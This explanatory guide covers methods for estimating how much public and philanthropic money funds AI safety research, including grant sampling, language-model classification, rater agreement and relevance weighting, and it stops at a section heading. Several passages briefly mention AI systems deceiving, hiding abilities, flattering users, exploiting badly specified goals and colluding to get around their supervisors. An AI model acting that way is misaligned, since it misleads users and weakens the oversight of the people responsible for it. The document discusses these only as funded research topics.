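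Compilers usually estimate precision by reading a sample of grants, and one very large grant can badly distort the estimate. Suppose a compiler reads 50 grants chosen at random from the $400 million, which consists of 760 grants of $500,000 each and one $20 million grant to a research centre. The centre's grant and 80 of the smaller ones are relevant, so the relevant money is $60 million, or 15% of the total.

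The sample will probably miss the centre, since each grant has about a 7% chance of selection. If five of the 50 small grants are relevant, precision appears to be 10%. With 60% recall, the estimated total is $67 million, a third below the true $100 million.

If the sample does include the centre, the result is much worse. The centre and five relevant small grants make up $22.5 million of the sample's $44.5 million, so precision appears to be 51% and the estimated total is about $337 million.

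The solution is to read all the largest grants and sample only the rest. Here the compiler would count the centre's $20 million in full. If five of 50 sampled small grants are relevant, then so is about 10% of the remaining $380 million, or $38 million. Adding the two gives $58 million, and dividing by 0.6 gives $97 million, very close to the true total. If grant sizes vary more widely, the compiler can divide the grants into several size bands and sample each one separately.

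Another option is to sample dollars instead of grants, as auditors do when checking accounts. The compiler picks 200 dollars at random from the total and reads the grant that each one belongs to. A $20 million grant is then 40 times as likely to come up as a $500,000 one, and the share of sampled dollars that belong to relevant grants directly estimates precision by dollar value. If 30 of the 200 dollars belong to relevant grants, the estimated precision is 15%, plus or minus about five percentage points. That uncertainty alone covers the three rows of the table above.

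Grants without amounts can't enter a sample of dollars, so they need an estimated amount first or a separate sample.

### Sorting abstracts with language models

A language model can read every abstract in a search result, which makes a much broader search practical. In *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to classify 58,746 NIH projects from fiscal 2025. They gave it each project's title, abstract and subject terms, and asked whether AI played a substantive part. It identified 9,363 AI projects, or 15.9%. They used a second prompt to sort those projects by use, type of AI and other categories, most of which had a fixed set of allowed answers.

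Schoeberl and Dohmen had found that only 2% of NIH grants were for AI. Some of the difference must be real growth, since their data ends in 2023, but the definitions also differ. A cancer project that uses machine learning to read scans counts as AI under Nananukul and Kejriwal's prompt, while Dimensions might place it only in cancer research. The wording of a prompt about safety could have an equally large effect. Asking whether a project mentions the safety of AI will produce a much higher funding total than asking whether its main aim is to reduce severe risks from advanced AI.

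*How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a similar method to find AI safety papers, classifying papers from three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026 with a language model. It found 2,328 safety papers, or 4.2% of the total, and the share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. These figures can't be converted into a share of public money, because companies and private donors fund many of the papers. But the rise suggests that a safety percentage from 2020 is a poor guide to grants awarded now.

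Another approach is to train a smaller classifier on examples. For English texts, CSET's *Identifying AI Research* found that a model trained on expert labels did much better than the alternatives it tested. To build a classifier for AI safety papers, CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory started with many simple rules, such as whether a paper contains certain keywords. It kept only rules with at least 74% precision, used them to label a large set of papers, and trained the classifier on those labels. Aristodemou, Appelt and colleagues instead trained a model on researchers' own judgements of how their work related to the UN's development goals (*Assessing the relevance of R&D funding towards societal goals*). Asking grant holders how their work relates to AI safety would provide information that abstracts leave out, though some might exaggerate the connection if they thought it would help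 them win funding.

Newer language models should make fewer reading errors than GPT-4o-mini, but they won't fix a vague definition. To check both the definition and the model, two people can label a random sample of abstracts without seeing the model's answers. If they often disagree, the definition needs work before anyone can judge the model. Once they agree, comparing their labels with the model's gives its precision and recall, again measured in money. The sample must exclude any abstracts used to improve the prompt, or the model will look more accurate than it is.

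The sample also has to include grants that the model rejected. Suppose a model screens 10,000 abstracts and marks 500 as relevant, 400 of them correctly. If just 1% of the 9,500 rejected abstracts are relevant, it has missed another 95, so its recall is 81%. Someone who read 100 of the rejected abstracts would have a 37% chance of finding no mistakes and might conclude that recall was perfect. It helps to read more of the borderline cases, such as rejected grants that contain a safety term or that the model classified with low confidence. Those cases should then form their own group in the calculation, like the largest grants.

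The model's recall applies only to the grants it read. If the original search found 90% of the relevant money and the model kept 80% of that, the overall recall is 72%, which is the figure to use in the formula. Saving the prompt, the model's version and its answer for each grant lets someone else repeat the count or change the definition without starting again.

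## Deciding whether a trustworthy-AI grant counts as safety

A search of grant records returns projects on safe, trustworthy, responsible or robust AI, and whoever compiles the total must decide which of them belong in a strict, middle or broad count. The labels are of limited help because funders use the same words for quite different research.

### What the labels mean

The EU's definition of trustworthy AI comes from an expert group that advised the European Commission. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), such AI is lawful, ethical and robust. It also has to meet seven requirements:

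- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

In the US, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) also has seven items, and "safe" is only one of them. The others are valid and reliable, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, privacy-enhanced, and fair. NIST defines a safe system as one that does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. That definition covers harm from a warehouse robot that breaks someone's arm as well as a catastrophe. NIST is revising the framework, so the list may change.

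In early 2025, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, issued a technical call on which it expected to spend about $40 million over five months. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) lists 21 research areas, most of which involve finding weaknesses in language models, detecting deceptive behaviour or understanding how models work internally. The main worry behind the list is that AI systems might pursue goals that nobody gave them.

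| Topic | EU requirements | NIST characteristics | Coefficient Giving's 2025 call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transparency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human oversight | Yes | Partly, as a way to keep systems safe | Yes |
| Accountability | Yes | Yes | No |
| Privacy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fairness | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deception by models | No | No | Yes |
| Loss of control | Not by name | Not by name | Yes |

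Robustness, transparency and oversight appear on all three lists, so grants on these topics are the most likely to fit a strict or middle count. But two grants on the same topic can have little in common. The EU's transparency requirement is that people should know when they are dealing with an AI system and get an explanation suited to them. Open Philanthropy wanted ways to use a model's internal activity to predict or change its behaviour. A project that explains loan decisions to customers would meet the EU requirement but would hardly help anyone find out whether a model is hiding its abilities.

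The meaning of "oversight" varies in the same way. The EU requirement is about keeping a person involved in what a system does. Open Philanthropy's "control evaluations" test whether several AI systems could work together to get around the people supervising them.

"Responsible AI" usually refers to how people and organisations build and use AI, as in Responsible AI UK's projects on policing and criminal justice. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) sorted conference papers by keyword and put both "responsible AI" and "trustworthy AI" on their ethics list. That classification fits many public grants, but not all research with these labels.

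### Labels that mislead

Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) shows that the label "trustworthy AI" can cover safety research. The agenda asks why models learn goals their developers didn't intend, how people can oversee systems more capable than themselves, and what can go wrong when many AI agents interact. Nearly all of it would fit a strict count. Schmidt Sciences offers up to $5 million a project under this heading, and a compiler who filed "trustworthy AI" under ethics would leave all of that money out of the safety total. The projects featured in *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* include work on deception and on the long-term safety of agents. These grants belong in the philanthropic total, but a public funder could use the label in the same way.

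The opposite mistake is to count a grant as AI safety just because its title includes a word like "safe" or "trustworthy". The NSF award to Notre Dame, *Security Foundations of Safe Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, is about protecting machines such as self-driving cars from attack. A $341,006 NSF award to the University of Florida has "trustworthy" in its title and pays for verifying autonomous driving, partly on small test vehicles. NSF also funds *High-Assurance Design of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Deep Contracts*, a project on designing vehicles, factory lines and wearable medical devices that rely on machine learning.

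One reason for this is historical. According to the NSF workshop report *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the need for safe robots and other autonomous machines prompted the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme. An engineer can define safety for a car fairly precisely, for example as not hitting anything. According to the report, safety for a chatbot is less well defined and more dependent on context.

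### Four questions to ask of an abstract

A rater should first check that AI is the subject of the project and not just its tool. A project that uses AI to spot hazards on building sites is about construction safety, so it belongs in none of the counts. A rater can decide most of the remaining cases by asking four questions.

1. **Which system does the project study?** Large language models, and agents built on them, are closest to the advanced AI that donors worry about. A small neural network that steers a car is further away.
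2. **Which failure does it try to prevent or detect?** Deception, escape from human control and help with building weapons all point to a strict count. Bias and leaks of personal data point to a broad one.
3. **How severe would the failure be?** NIST's definition of "safe" has no minimum, so the donors' threshold is more useful here. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance excludes work without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI".
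4. **Would the method carry over to more capable models?** Open Philanthropy used a similar test in its technical call, accepting projects that didn't study language models if their insights were "plausibly transferable" to them.

A grant goes into the strict count if it is aimed at a failure that could be catastrophic in advanced AI. The aim can come from the programme instead of the abstract, as with ARIA's mathematical projects. A grant without such an aim goes into the middle count if its method would plausibly carry over. Any other grant with one of the labels goes into the broad count only.

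An abstract that never mentions severe risks is only weak evidence that the project isn't aimed at reducing them. Open Philanthropy told applicants that it might ask them to connect their proposals to its concerns. NSF judges proposals on intellectual merit and broader impacts, so its applicants have more reason to write about hospitals and student training than about loss of control. If a large sum depends on how the grant is classified, the project's papers are worth reading too.

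### Six awards

The six awards below are all from NSF, and four appeared in earlier sections. The other two are *A Safety-Aware Learning Framework for Identifying and Mitigating Risks in Human-LLM Interactions*, about medical uses of language models, and *Flow-Based Reconfiguration for Next-Generation Foundation Models*, worth $599,989. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks.

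| Award | System | Failure | Severity | Would the method carry over? | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard: generative AI safety | Generative AI | Behaviour that nobody intended | Potentially catastrophic in the long term | Yes | Strict |
| Institute for AI in weather, climate and oceans | Forecasting models | Wrong or unexplained forecasts | Serious, but the danger is the weather | Mostly no | Broad only |
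| Nebraska and Augusta: safety assessment | Self-driving cars and robots | Collisions | A few deaths at a time | Perhaps | Middle, disputed |
| Robust fine-tuning | Large models, including language models | Attacks that bypass safeguards | Not specified | Yes | Middle; strict disputed |
| Language models in healthcare | Chatbots that advise patients | Over-reliance and unsafe influence | Grave for individual patients | Perhaps | Broad; middle disputed |
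| Flow-based reconfiguration | Foundation models, partly for sensor data | Unreliable outputs that nobody notices | Moderate | In part | Part in middle, disputed |

The Harvard project is one of the clearest public awards to count as safety, since its title, as listed by NSF, covers the safety of generative AI in the "near and long term". The weather institute clearly belongs in neither the strict nor the middle count. A missed storm warning can lead to deaths, but the danger comes from the storm rather than the AI. Counting the institute because its name includes "trustworthy AI" would add about $4 million a year to a total.

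The Nebraska and Augusta project is disputed because it studies autonomous cars rather than language models. According to the NSF abstract, the researchers are developing a mathematical language for stating how a system should behave over time when its neural networks are uncertain. Their tools will produce a yes-or-no verdict and a numerical measure of safety, and the researchers will test the tools on small autonomous cars. For the tools to help with language models, they would have to work on much larger networks, and someone would have to define safe behaviour for a chatbot as exactly as for a car.

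*Human–AI Safety* (2024) proposes a roadmap for combining safety assurances from control engineering with generative AI. So at least some researchers expect methods like these to transfer, though the roadmap doesn't show that they do. The award seems to belong in the middle count. Open Philanthropy also helped fund the work, so a philanthropic total may already include part of the cost of testing small cars.

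The researchers' aim is unclear in the case of the robust fine-tuning award. The NSF project develops the self-correcting language models mentioned earlier, as well as ways to adapt a large model without losing what it already does well. Open Philanthropy marked two closely related areas as favourites, jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) and alternatives to the usual training against attacks. But working on a similar topic doesn't show that the researchers have the same aim as Open Philanthropy, so on the abstract alone the award belongs in the middle count.

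The healthcare award concerns present harm. The researchers are concerned that patients may trust automated advice too much, or that a model may unintentionally push them towards unsafe decisions, especially in mental health and addiction recovery. These harms aren't catastrophic in the donors' sense, but Schmidt Sciences' agenda includes a very similar question about when models reinforce manipulative or approval-seeking behaviour in long conversations with users. The project has a good claim to the middle count if it produces a general way to detect such influence, but it belongs only in the broad count if it produces rules for addiction clinics.

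The last award combines two kinds of work. One is recognising when a foundation model's output is unreliable, which is useful for safety in almost any setting. The other is adapting models to new kinds of sensors for health monitoring and smart homes, which mostly makes them more useful. A relevance weight therefore suits this award better than counting all or none of the $599,989.

### Using two raters

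One person's answers to these questions are hard to check, so it is better for two people to rate the same grants separately and publish how often their initial ratings agreed. They can settle disagreements between themselves or ask a third person to decide.

Simple percentage agreement can be misleading when few grants are relevant. In this invented example, two raters judge 100 grants.

| | Rater B counts it | Rater B leaves it out |
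|---|---|---|
| **Rater A counts it** | 6 | 4 |
| **Rater A leaves it out** | 4 | 86 |

They agree on 92% of the grants, which sounds excellent. But at least one of them counted 14 grants, and they agreed on only six of those. Most of their agreement is about grants that obviously don't belong. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

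Each rater counts 10% of the grants. By chance, both would count the same grant 1% of the time and both would leave it out 81% of the time, so chance agreement is 82%. With observed agreement of 92%, kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. When raters choose between strict, middle and broad, a weighted version of kappa gives partial credit for choosing adjacent categories.

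It is easy to report percentage agreement as Cohen's kappa by mistake. Roytburg and Miller had two people check 120 of a language model's decisions about which papers to keep, and reported a kappa of 0.925 with 111 examples. But 111 divided by 120 is exactly 0.925, so the figure seems to be percentage agreement. In the full dataset, the model kept a little over half of the papers it read. If the two annotators kept a similar share of their sample, kappa would be about 0.85. That is still high, but the gap between the two measures would be larger for funding data, where relevant grants are much rarer.

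For a funding total, the raters should also report their disagreement in dollars, because a reader can do more with a range of totals than with a kappa of 0.56. Suppose the six grants that both raters counted in the example are worth $4 million, the four that only Rater A counted are worth $3 million, and the four that only Rater B counted are worth $1 million. Rater A's total is then $7 million and Rater B's is $5 million. The full range runs from $4 million, if only the grants both counted are included, to $8 million, if every grant either rater counted is included.

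The choice of raters also matters, because two people from the same organisation may agree because of shared assumptions. Roytburg and Miller asked one graduate researcher with expertise in safety and one with expertise in ethics to review their keywords, and a similar pairing would work for grants. It would also help to mix in some of Coefficient Giving's grants and hide every funder's name, so that raters have to judge an interpretability project the same way whoever paid for it.

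### How far safety and ethics research overlap

If safety and ethics researchers were two separate groups, someone compiling totals could save time by classifying grants according to who holds them. Roytburg and Miller's study helps test whether the groups are separate. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, using keywords and a language model, and found 6,442 about safety or ethics. About 45% of these matched only safety keywords, 46% only ethics keywords, and 9.5% both.

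Among authors with more than one paper, 83.1% of co-authorships were within the same group. The figures for each field are lower, at 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. Authors who publish in both fields may account for the difference, so the separate figures are safer to quote.

Other results suggest a smaller divide. Of the pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9% are connected within five steps through shared co-authors, compared with 21.5% if the researchers' labels were random. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers are connected this way, so by this measure ethics researchers are no closer to one another than to safety researchers. Roytburg and Miller also stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two fields. That share was still 53% with shuffled labels, so most of the concentration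 comes from how co-authorship works in general.

The topic split depends heavily on the keywords. "Interpretability" and "explainability" are on the safety list, while "transparency" and "trustworthy AI" are on the ethics list, although researchers often use these words for the same work. In a test with 75 unrelated papers, the keywords alone wrongly matched 41% to safety and 56% to ethics, so Roytburg and Miller added the language model.

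The study doesn't cover citations, which Roytburg and Miller considered too noisy a sign of collaboration. Safety researchers could use ethics papers heavily without ever co-writing a paper with an ethics researcher, and the reverse could also be true. Such use would matter more than co-authorship to someone classifying grants, because it would show whether one field's methods are useful in the other.

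Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had published on both safety and ethics. A grant holder's previous work is therefore a weak guide to what a new grant is for, and classifying the grant requires reading its abstract.

### Whether aims, methods or harms should decide

People who prefer the strict count usually want to know how much money goes to preventing catastrophe, because a small amount is a reason to give more. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* states as background that US federal agencies have little interest in alignment research, which leaves most safety organisations dependent on donors. (Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, and the article gives no figures for federal spending.) If this is right, adding robot and fairness grants to the total would hide the funding gap it is meant to show.

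They also doubt that anyone will solve these problems by accident. The Effective Altruism Forum post *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* argues for counting adjacent academic work, and several commenters object. One thinks alignment probably needs "really focused attention", and that people with other goals won't help much with the core problems. Another compares the field to animal welfare, which is still neglected even though many academics study animals.

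The post's case rests on technical content. A method for seeing inside a neural network works equally well whether its inventor was motivated by extinction risk or by academic publication. The post notes that transparency, a fashionable topic in universities, was a core part of six of 11 proposals for aligning very advanced AI. It also lists academic ideas that safety researchers later took up, such as inferring a person's goals from their behaviour. Another of its examples is Stanford's Center for AI Safety, which worked on many of the relevant topics without mentioning advanced AI or alignment.

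One commenter replies that the post's own examples weaken its case, because it lists nine academic contributions from about two decades and then two from the safety community in a single year that seem more important. The author answers that the nine were only the ones that came to mind. The author also concedes in the post that it doesn't settle how often scientists solve a problem they weren't trying to solve. This is the central question, and the answer probably varies by topic. Mainstream researchers have plenty of reasons to make models robust, but at least until recently they had far fewer to study models that pretend to share their developers' aims.

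A definition based on aims can also be circular. If safety means whatever the main donors are trying to do, they will unsurprisingly pay for most of it. The strict count isn't completely circular, since the UK AI Security Institute and ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme both easily qualify. But it can exclude an NSF project simply because nobody asked the researchers about catastrophic risk.

Other critics of the donors' definition argue that harm happening now is a safety problem too. Ordinary usage supports them, as does NIST's definition, which covers any danger to life or health. Roytburg and Miller describe a related "distraction argument" that a focus on unlikely catastrophes takes money and attention from people whom AI already harms, often in marginalised groups. On this view, a total that leaves out biased policing software is part of the problem, because it influences which harms funders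 think matter.

The best reply is that putting research in separate categories doesn't rank its importance. Someone who thinks research on biased policing software deserves more money needs to know how much it receives, and a combined total would hide both that figure and spending on loss of control. Defenders of the strict count sometimes add that calls for justice or inclusivity are hard to turn into engineering, which Roytburg and Miller call the "scoping argument". That may be a fair point about some research, but it is irrelevant to what the word "safety" should cover.

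The line between present and future harm is not always clear. Schmidt Sciences says that deployed systems already flatter users, deceive and exploit badly specified goals, and it regards these failures as early cases of the misalignment it is worried about. A grant to study flattery in today's chatbots could therefore fit the strict count if the researchers want to know how the behaviour changes in more capable models. This is a reason to classify grants by the type of failure they study rather than by whether the failure has happened yet.

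Which count to use depends on the claim being made. The strict count is right for claims about how neglected AI safety is, as long as the same four questions are applied to donors' grants as to public ones. The middle count is better for estimating how much research safety teams could draw on. The broad count mainly shows how much governments spend under these labels, and comparing it with a strict philanthropic total would make governments look far more generous than they are.

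## Weighting academic research that is only partly relevant

Some grants, like the NSF award on reconfiguring foundation models, pay for both safety research and other work. Someone compiling a total can give such a grant a relevance weight, the fraction counted as safety funding. At a weight of 0.5, the $599,989 award adds about $300,000 to the total.

A compiler can choose a weight for each grant after reading its abstract, or apply a single fraction to a whole budget. The single fraction is much quicker but depends on large guesses. The best-known attempt to estimate this fraction is in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, the 2020 forum post that argued for counting adjacent academic work.

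### The 2020 model

The author starts with a rough estimate of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI. The post counts academics at dedicated safety centres separately, with the rest of the safety field. For everyone else, the share of work that helps with controlling extremely advanced AI is:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

The values in the table are only for illustration and aren't the author's own.

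| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| C | Share of AI research that is about capabilities, or making systems more powerful | 0.8 |
| S | Share of AI research that is about short-term safety, or making current systems safe | 0.1 |
| CS | Share of capabilities research that overlaps with short-term safety | 0.1 |
| SL | Share of short-term safety research that overlaps with long-term safety | 0.2 |

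C × CS × SL covers capabilities research that also helps with safety. Robustness is a common example, since a system that fails on noisy input is both less safe and less useful. In the comments, the author quotes another example from the researcher Ben Garfinkel. A cleaning robot trained only to minimise dust might rip open a couch cushion to get at the dust inside, so nobody would want to use one until researchers found a way to give it better goals.

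S × SL covers research already about making current systems safe. With the values in the table, the capabilities part is 1.6% of all academic AI research and the safety part is 2%, for a total of 3.6%.

The author then applies an 80% discount, assuming that adjacent academic work achieves a fifth as much as work aimed directly at advanced AI. That leaves 0.72%. On these figures, the 84,000 to 103,000 academics contribute as much as about 600 to 740 dedicated safety researchers. The post cites a review that found only about 110 AI safety researchers who published in 2019.

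The reasons for the discount include paperwork, pressure to publish quickly and pressure to conform. The author set the discount high to get a lower bound, and ignored universities' advantages, such as more senior researchers who can train newcomers. The author was confident that academics make a notable contribution but not in the particular numbers, and warned that the model's averages "are not to be trusted".

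### Applying the model to a budget

Suppose governments spend $1 billion a year on academic AI research. The table shows how much of it counts at different discounts, using the same 3.6%.

| Discount | Share counted | Amount counted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6% | $36 million |
| 80% | 0.72% | $7.2 million |
| 95% | 0.18% | $1.8 million |
| 98% | 0.07% | $0.7 million |

Raising the discount from 80% to 95% cuts the result to a quarter, because the part that remains falls from 20% to 5%. One commenter on the post was unsure whether research on a relevant topic is 10% or 98% less useful when it is done for other reasons. With those two discounts, the $1 billion budget gives $32 million or $0.7 million, respectively.

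SL matters most of the four values in the formula because it multiplies everything else. Doubling it doubles the result, while doubling S adds 56% and doubling CS adds 44%. SL is also the hardest to measure, because nobody knows how well methods developed for current systems will work on much more advanced ones. If those methods don't transfer at all, the direct technical contribution is zero.

There is a good case for leaving the discount out of a funding total. The discount estimates how much the research achieves, while a funding total only measures what people spend on it. Compilers don't reduce Coefficient Giving's grants to account for projects that achieved little. A comparison of achievements would need to discount both public and philanthropic money.

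The 3.6% is a share of all AI research, so it works only on a whole AI budget. The FAS study's sample implied that about $27 million of NSF's computer science money for AI went to robustness and interpretability. That figure already excludes the irrelevant grants, so only SL still applies. With SL at 0.2, the weighted amount is about $5 million. Multiplying by 3.6% instead would give about $1 million, because it would remove the irrelevant work twice.

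### Whether the discount is large enough

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thought there was about a 30% chance that the author was roughly right about the two groups' relative contributions. He thought it more likely that the discount was too small. He estimated that dedicated safety researchers had done about 70% of the work, measured by value, which would imply a discount well above 80%.

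With the illustrative values, the discount would be more than 98%. If dedicated researchers do 70% of the work, academics do the other 30%, or three sevenths as much. With 110 dedicated researchers, the academic contribution then equals the work of about 47 of them. That contribution is spread over 3,000 to 3,700 people (3.6% of all academics in the model), so each one's work would count for less than 2% of a dedicated researcher's.

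The discount depends on who counts as a dedicated researcher. An AI safety mailing list also mentioned in the post has 400 members, most of them junior. Using 400 instead of 110 lowers the discount to about 95%.

Shlegeris also doubted that senior academics would necessarily have useful things to say about safety research. The author had assumed that general AI research skills transfer fairly well, and recognised that their disagreement might also depend on this assumption.

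The author agreed that measuring value would be better than counting people, and had used headcount because it was easier. They asked whether anyone had reviewed the contributions to alignment so far, and later wrote of the post, "I think the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound." The exchange shows that informed people can disagree by a factor of ten or more, but it doesn't settle how large the discount should be, because Shlegeris's 70% is also a judgement.

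Another commenter objected to giving any credit for capabilities research, because most mainstream AI research seemed either neutral for safety or more helpful to capabilities. Someone who accepts this can set CS to zero, which reduces the relevant share from 3.6% to 2%.

### What adjacent research means for neglectedness

The author mainly challenged the claim that AI safety is neglected, meaning that it gets few resources for its importance. People in effective altruism cite this claim to argue for working on AI safety or donating to it, since extra money tends to achieve more in fields that have little. If adjacent academic research does some of the same work, the field is less neglected than the philanthropic total suggests.

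One objection to counting adjacent research is that few people would call animal welfare well funded just because zoology is a large field. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours argued more generally that almost every cause has a large adjacent field, so counting adjacent work makes AI safety a lower priority only if AI safety benefits more from such work than other causes do.

Todd did think the effect was larger for causes that look very small. Adding $50 million of adjacent research increases the resources of a $100 million field by half, but increases those of climate philanthropy, at $9 billion or more, by less than 1%.

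The author accepted that the ranking of causes would stay the same if they all benefited equally. But the absolute amount matters for planning, because people in a small field need to know whether thousands of academics are about to join them. The author thought AI safety should probably remain a priority, since even the larger total was tiny compared with investment in capabilities.

A single weighted total can also hide gaps. One commenter pointed out that some areas of safety can substitute for each other, while others are all necessary. If advanced AI has to be both robust and aligned, spending $50 million on robustness doesn't make up for spending nothing on alignment. A donor considering a grant for research on deceptive models needs to know how much public money goes to that topic, so it is better to publish weighted amounts by topic as well as in total.

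### McAleese's estimate in dollars

McAleese used a separate model to estimate the dollar value of the academic contribution at between $220,000 and $64 million a year, with a best guess of $1 million. Adding the NSF programme raised the figure for 2023 to $11 million.

The top of the range is about 290 times the bottom, mainly because the low figure includes only academics connected to effective altruism, while the high one also includes contributions from other academics. McAleese chose a figure near the bottom because he wanted a conservative estimate that excluded research funded by donors such as Open Philanthropy. He believed that those donors funded most of the academic safety groups.

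That rule should also have reduced the $11 million, since Open Philanthropy paid a quarter of the NSF programme's cost. If Open Philanthropy paid the same share in both years, the 2023 total would be $8.5 million.

The 2020 model produces a similarly wide range from fairly ordinary disagreements. With a budget of $1 billion, the result rises 200-fold, from $180,000 with an SL of 0.05 and a 98% discount to $36 million with an SL of 0.4 and a 50% discount.

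### Newer counts of academic research

Both estimates are now mainly of historical interest. In 2020 few academics worked on large language models, so the link between their research and advanced AI was often speculative. Many academics now study the kind of system donors worry about. *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* predicted that academic-style safety research would become less neglected because of universities' growing interest.

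There doesn't seem to be a newer estimate of the academic contribution in dollars, but several studies have counted papers. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. They defined safety as aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and put ethics and the reliability of narrower systems in separate categories. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched leading conferences for a much wider set of keywords, including ones for hate speech and factual errors.

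*Still a drop in the bucket*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), also uses a broad definition but covers AI research well beyond the top conferences. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers only generative AI papers from five companies and six US universities.

| Count | Research covered | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Silva and Oduro | Ten AI and AI ethics conferences | 0.5% in 2020, 6.4% in 2025 |
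| Chalkidis and Søgaard | Leading machine learning and language conferences | About 9% in 2022, 12% in 2025 |
| ETO | AI articles with English titles and abstracts | About 2% for 2018–2023 |
| Strauss and colleagues | Generative AI papers from six US universities | 13% for January 2020 to March 2025 |

The share in ETO's data is low despite its broad definition, probably because the data includes many articles that apply AI to other subjects, which rarely appear at the top conferences. Public AI budgets also fund a lot of applied work, so ETO's 2% may be a better guide to the safety share of those budgets than the conference figures. But it is the oldest of the four figures, and safety articles in ETO's data grew by 312% from 2018 to 2023.

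These counts can replace the guess for S in the 2020 model. With S at 0.02, the relevant share falls from 3.6% to 2%. With S at 0.12, it rises to 4%. A sixfold difference in S therefore only doubles the result, and SL is still the larger uncertainty.

SL may well be higher now than in 2020. In 2025, the share of papers that met Silva and Oduro's narrow definition was about half the share that met Chalkidis and Søgaard's broad one. If SL were 0.5 and S were 0.12, the relevant share would be 10%, or $100 million of a $1 billion budget before any discount. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different conferences and some of Silva and Oduro's papers might not match the broader keywords. A paper can also meet a narrow definition even if its methods don't work on more advanced systems.

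Dedicated safety organisations and donors account for a shrinking share of this research. In the language-model count of three conferences described earlier, five of nine safety papers in 2019 had links to organisations or funders on a list of such groups, compared with only 150 of 954 in 2026. The list is incomplete and companies paid for some of the other papers, so we can't credit governments with all the rest. Still, McAleese's assumption that donors fund most academic safety research looks much weaker than it did in 2023.

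The $1 million figure also looks too low now, based on headcounts. In 2025, McAleese estimated that about 620 people worked full time at technical AI safety organisations, roughly 130 of them in university groups. At an assumed $100,000 each, those 130 people would cost $13 million a year. Donors pay for some of them, but McAleese's list leaves out many academics who work on safety without using the label.

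Anyone using papers to estimate a university's contribution should also account for shared authorship, or they could count the same paper in full for several universities. Strauss and colleagues gave each institution credit in proportion to its share of a paper's authors, so a university with two of four authors got half a paper. This reduced the academic total for all generative AI papers from 6,104 to 3,578.

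### Different weights for different topics

Assigning a weight to each research topic is a compromise between reading every grant and applying one fraction to a whole budget. In 2020 the AI researcher Critch published scores out of ten for how much various research areas help prevent existential risk from AI. Robustness to unfamiliar conditions got 1, fairness 6, and interpretability and accountability 8 each. Critch called the scores "entirely subjective" but explained the reasoning behind them.

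Critch's scores nearly reverse the usual order, which puts robustness ahead of fairness. Critch gave robustness a low score partly because research on it paid little attention to how multiple AI systems and institutions interact. Fairness scored higher because showing that AI can meet a fairness rule makes it harder for companies to dismiss regulation as impossible. Critch expected that to help with later rules against more severe risks.

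A commenter on the 2020 post disagreed about interpretability. They thought over 90% of research on explaining AI decisions did little to show how the systems work internally, and so was irrelevant to existential risk.

The table applies two sets of weights to NSF's computer science funding for AI, using the shares from the FAS study. The first set is Critch's scores converted to fractions. The second is invented to represent a compiler who values robustness, agrees with the commenter and leaves out fairness.

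| Topic | Estimated funding | Critch's scores as weights | Invented weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | $20.5 million | 0.1: $2.1 million | 0.5: $10.3 million |
| Interpretability | $6.8 million | 0.8: $5.5 million | 0.1: $0.7 million |
| Fairness | $6.8 million | 0.6: $4.1 million | 0: $0 |
| Total | $34.2 million | $11.6 million | $10.9 million |

The two sets give almost the same total, although they differ on every topic. A reader who saw only the totals might think the sets agreed. Critch also didn't intend the scores as fractions of funding, so a compiler who used them this way would have to explain that choice.

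### Publishing weighted amounts

Because the weights are judgements, a compiler should publish each one with a sentence explaining it, preferably in a spreadsheet where readers can enter their own weights. The compiler should apply the same weights to donors' grants.

Reporting a range is also more honest than reporting a single figure. For the $27 million of NSF money for robustness and interpretability, an SL of 0.2 gives about $5 million, while values from 0.05 to 0.5 give $1 million to $14 million. Varying one weight at a time shows which disagreement affects the total most.

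Weighted amounts should stay in their own column, next to the amount awarded. Readers can check a $600,000 award against NSF's records, but not the $300,000 that a compiler decided to count. If the table gives only the weighted figure, someone may later mistake it for the full award and weight it again.

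## Removing double counts and computing each funder's share

After choosing a count and applying any weights, a compiler has to add up the amounts without including the same money twice. Double counting is most likely when several funders pay into one programme, because each may announce its own share, the programme's total, or both.

A simple ledger prevents most of these errors. Each row is one payment, with columns for the original payer, any body that passes the money on, the recipient, the amount, the year, and whether it is cash or a gift in kind. The compiler adds up the amounts by original payer. A programme's total never gets its own row, but the compiler can use it to check that the programme's payments are all listed.

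### Private money in public programmes

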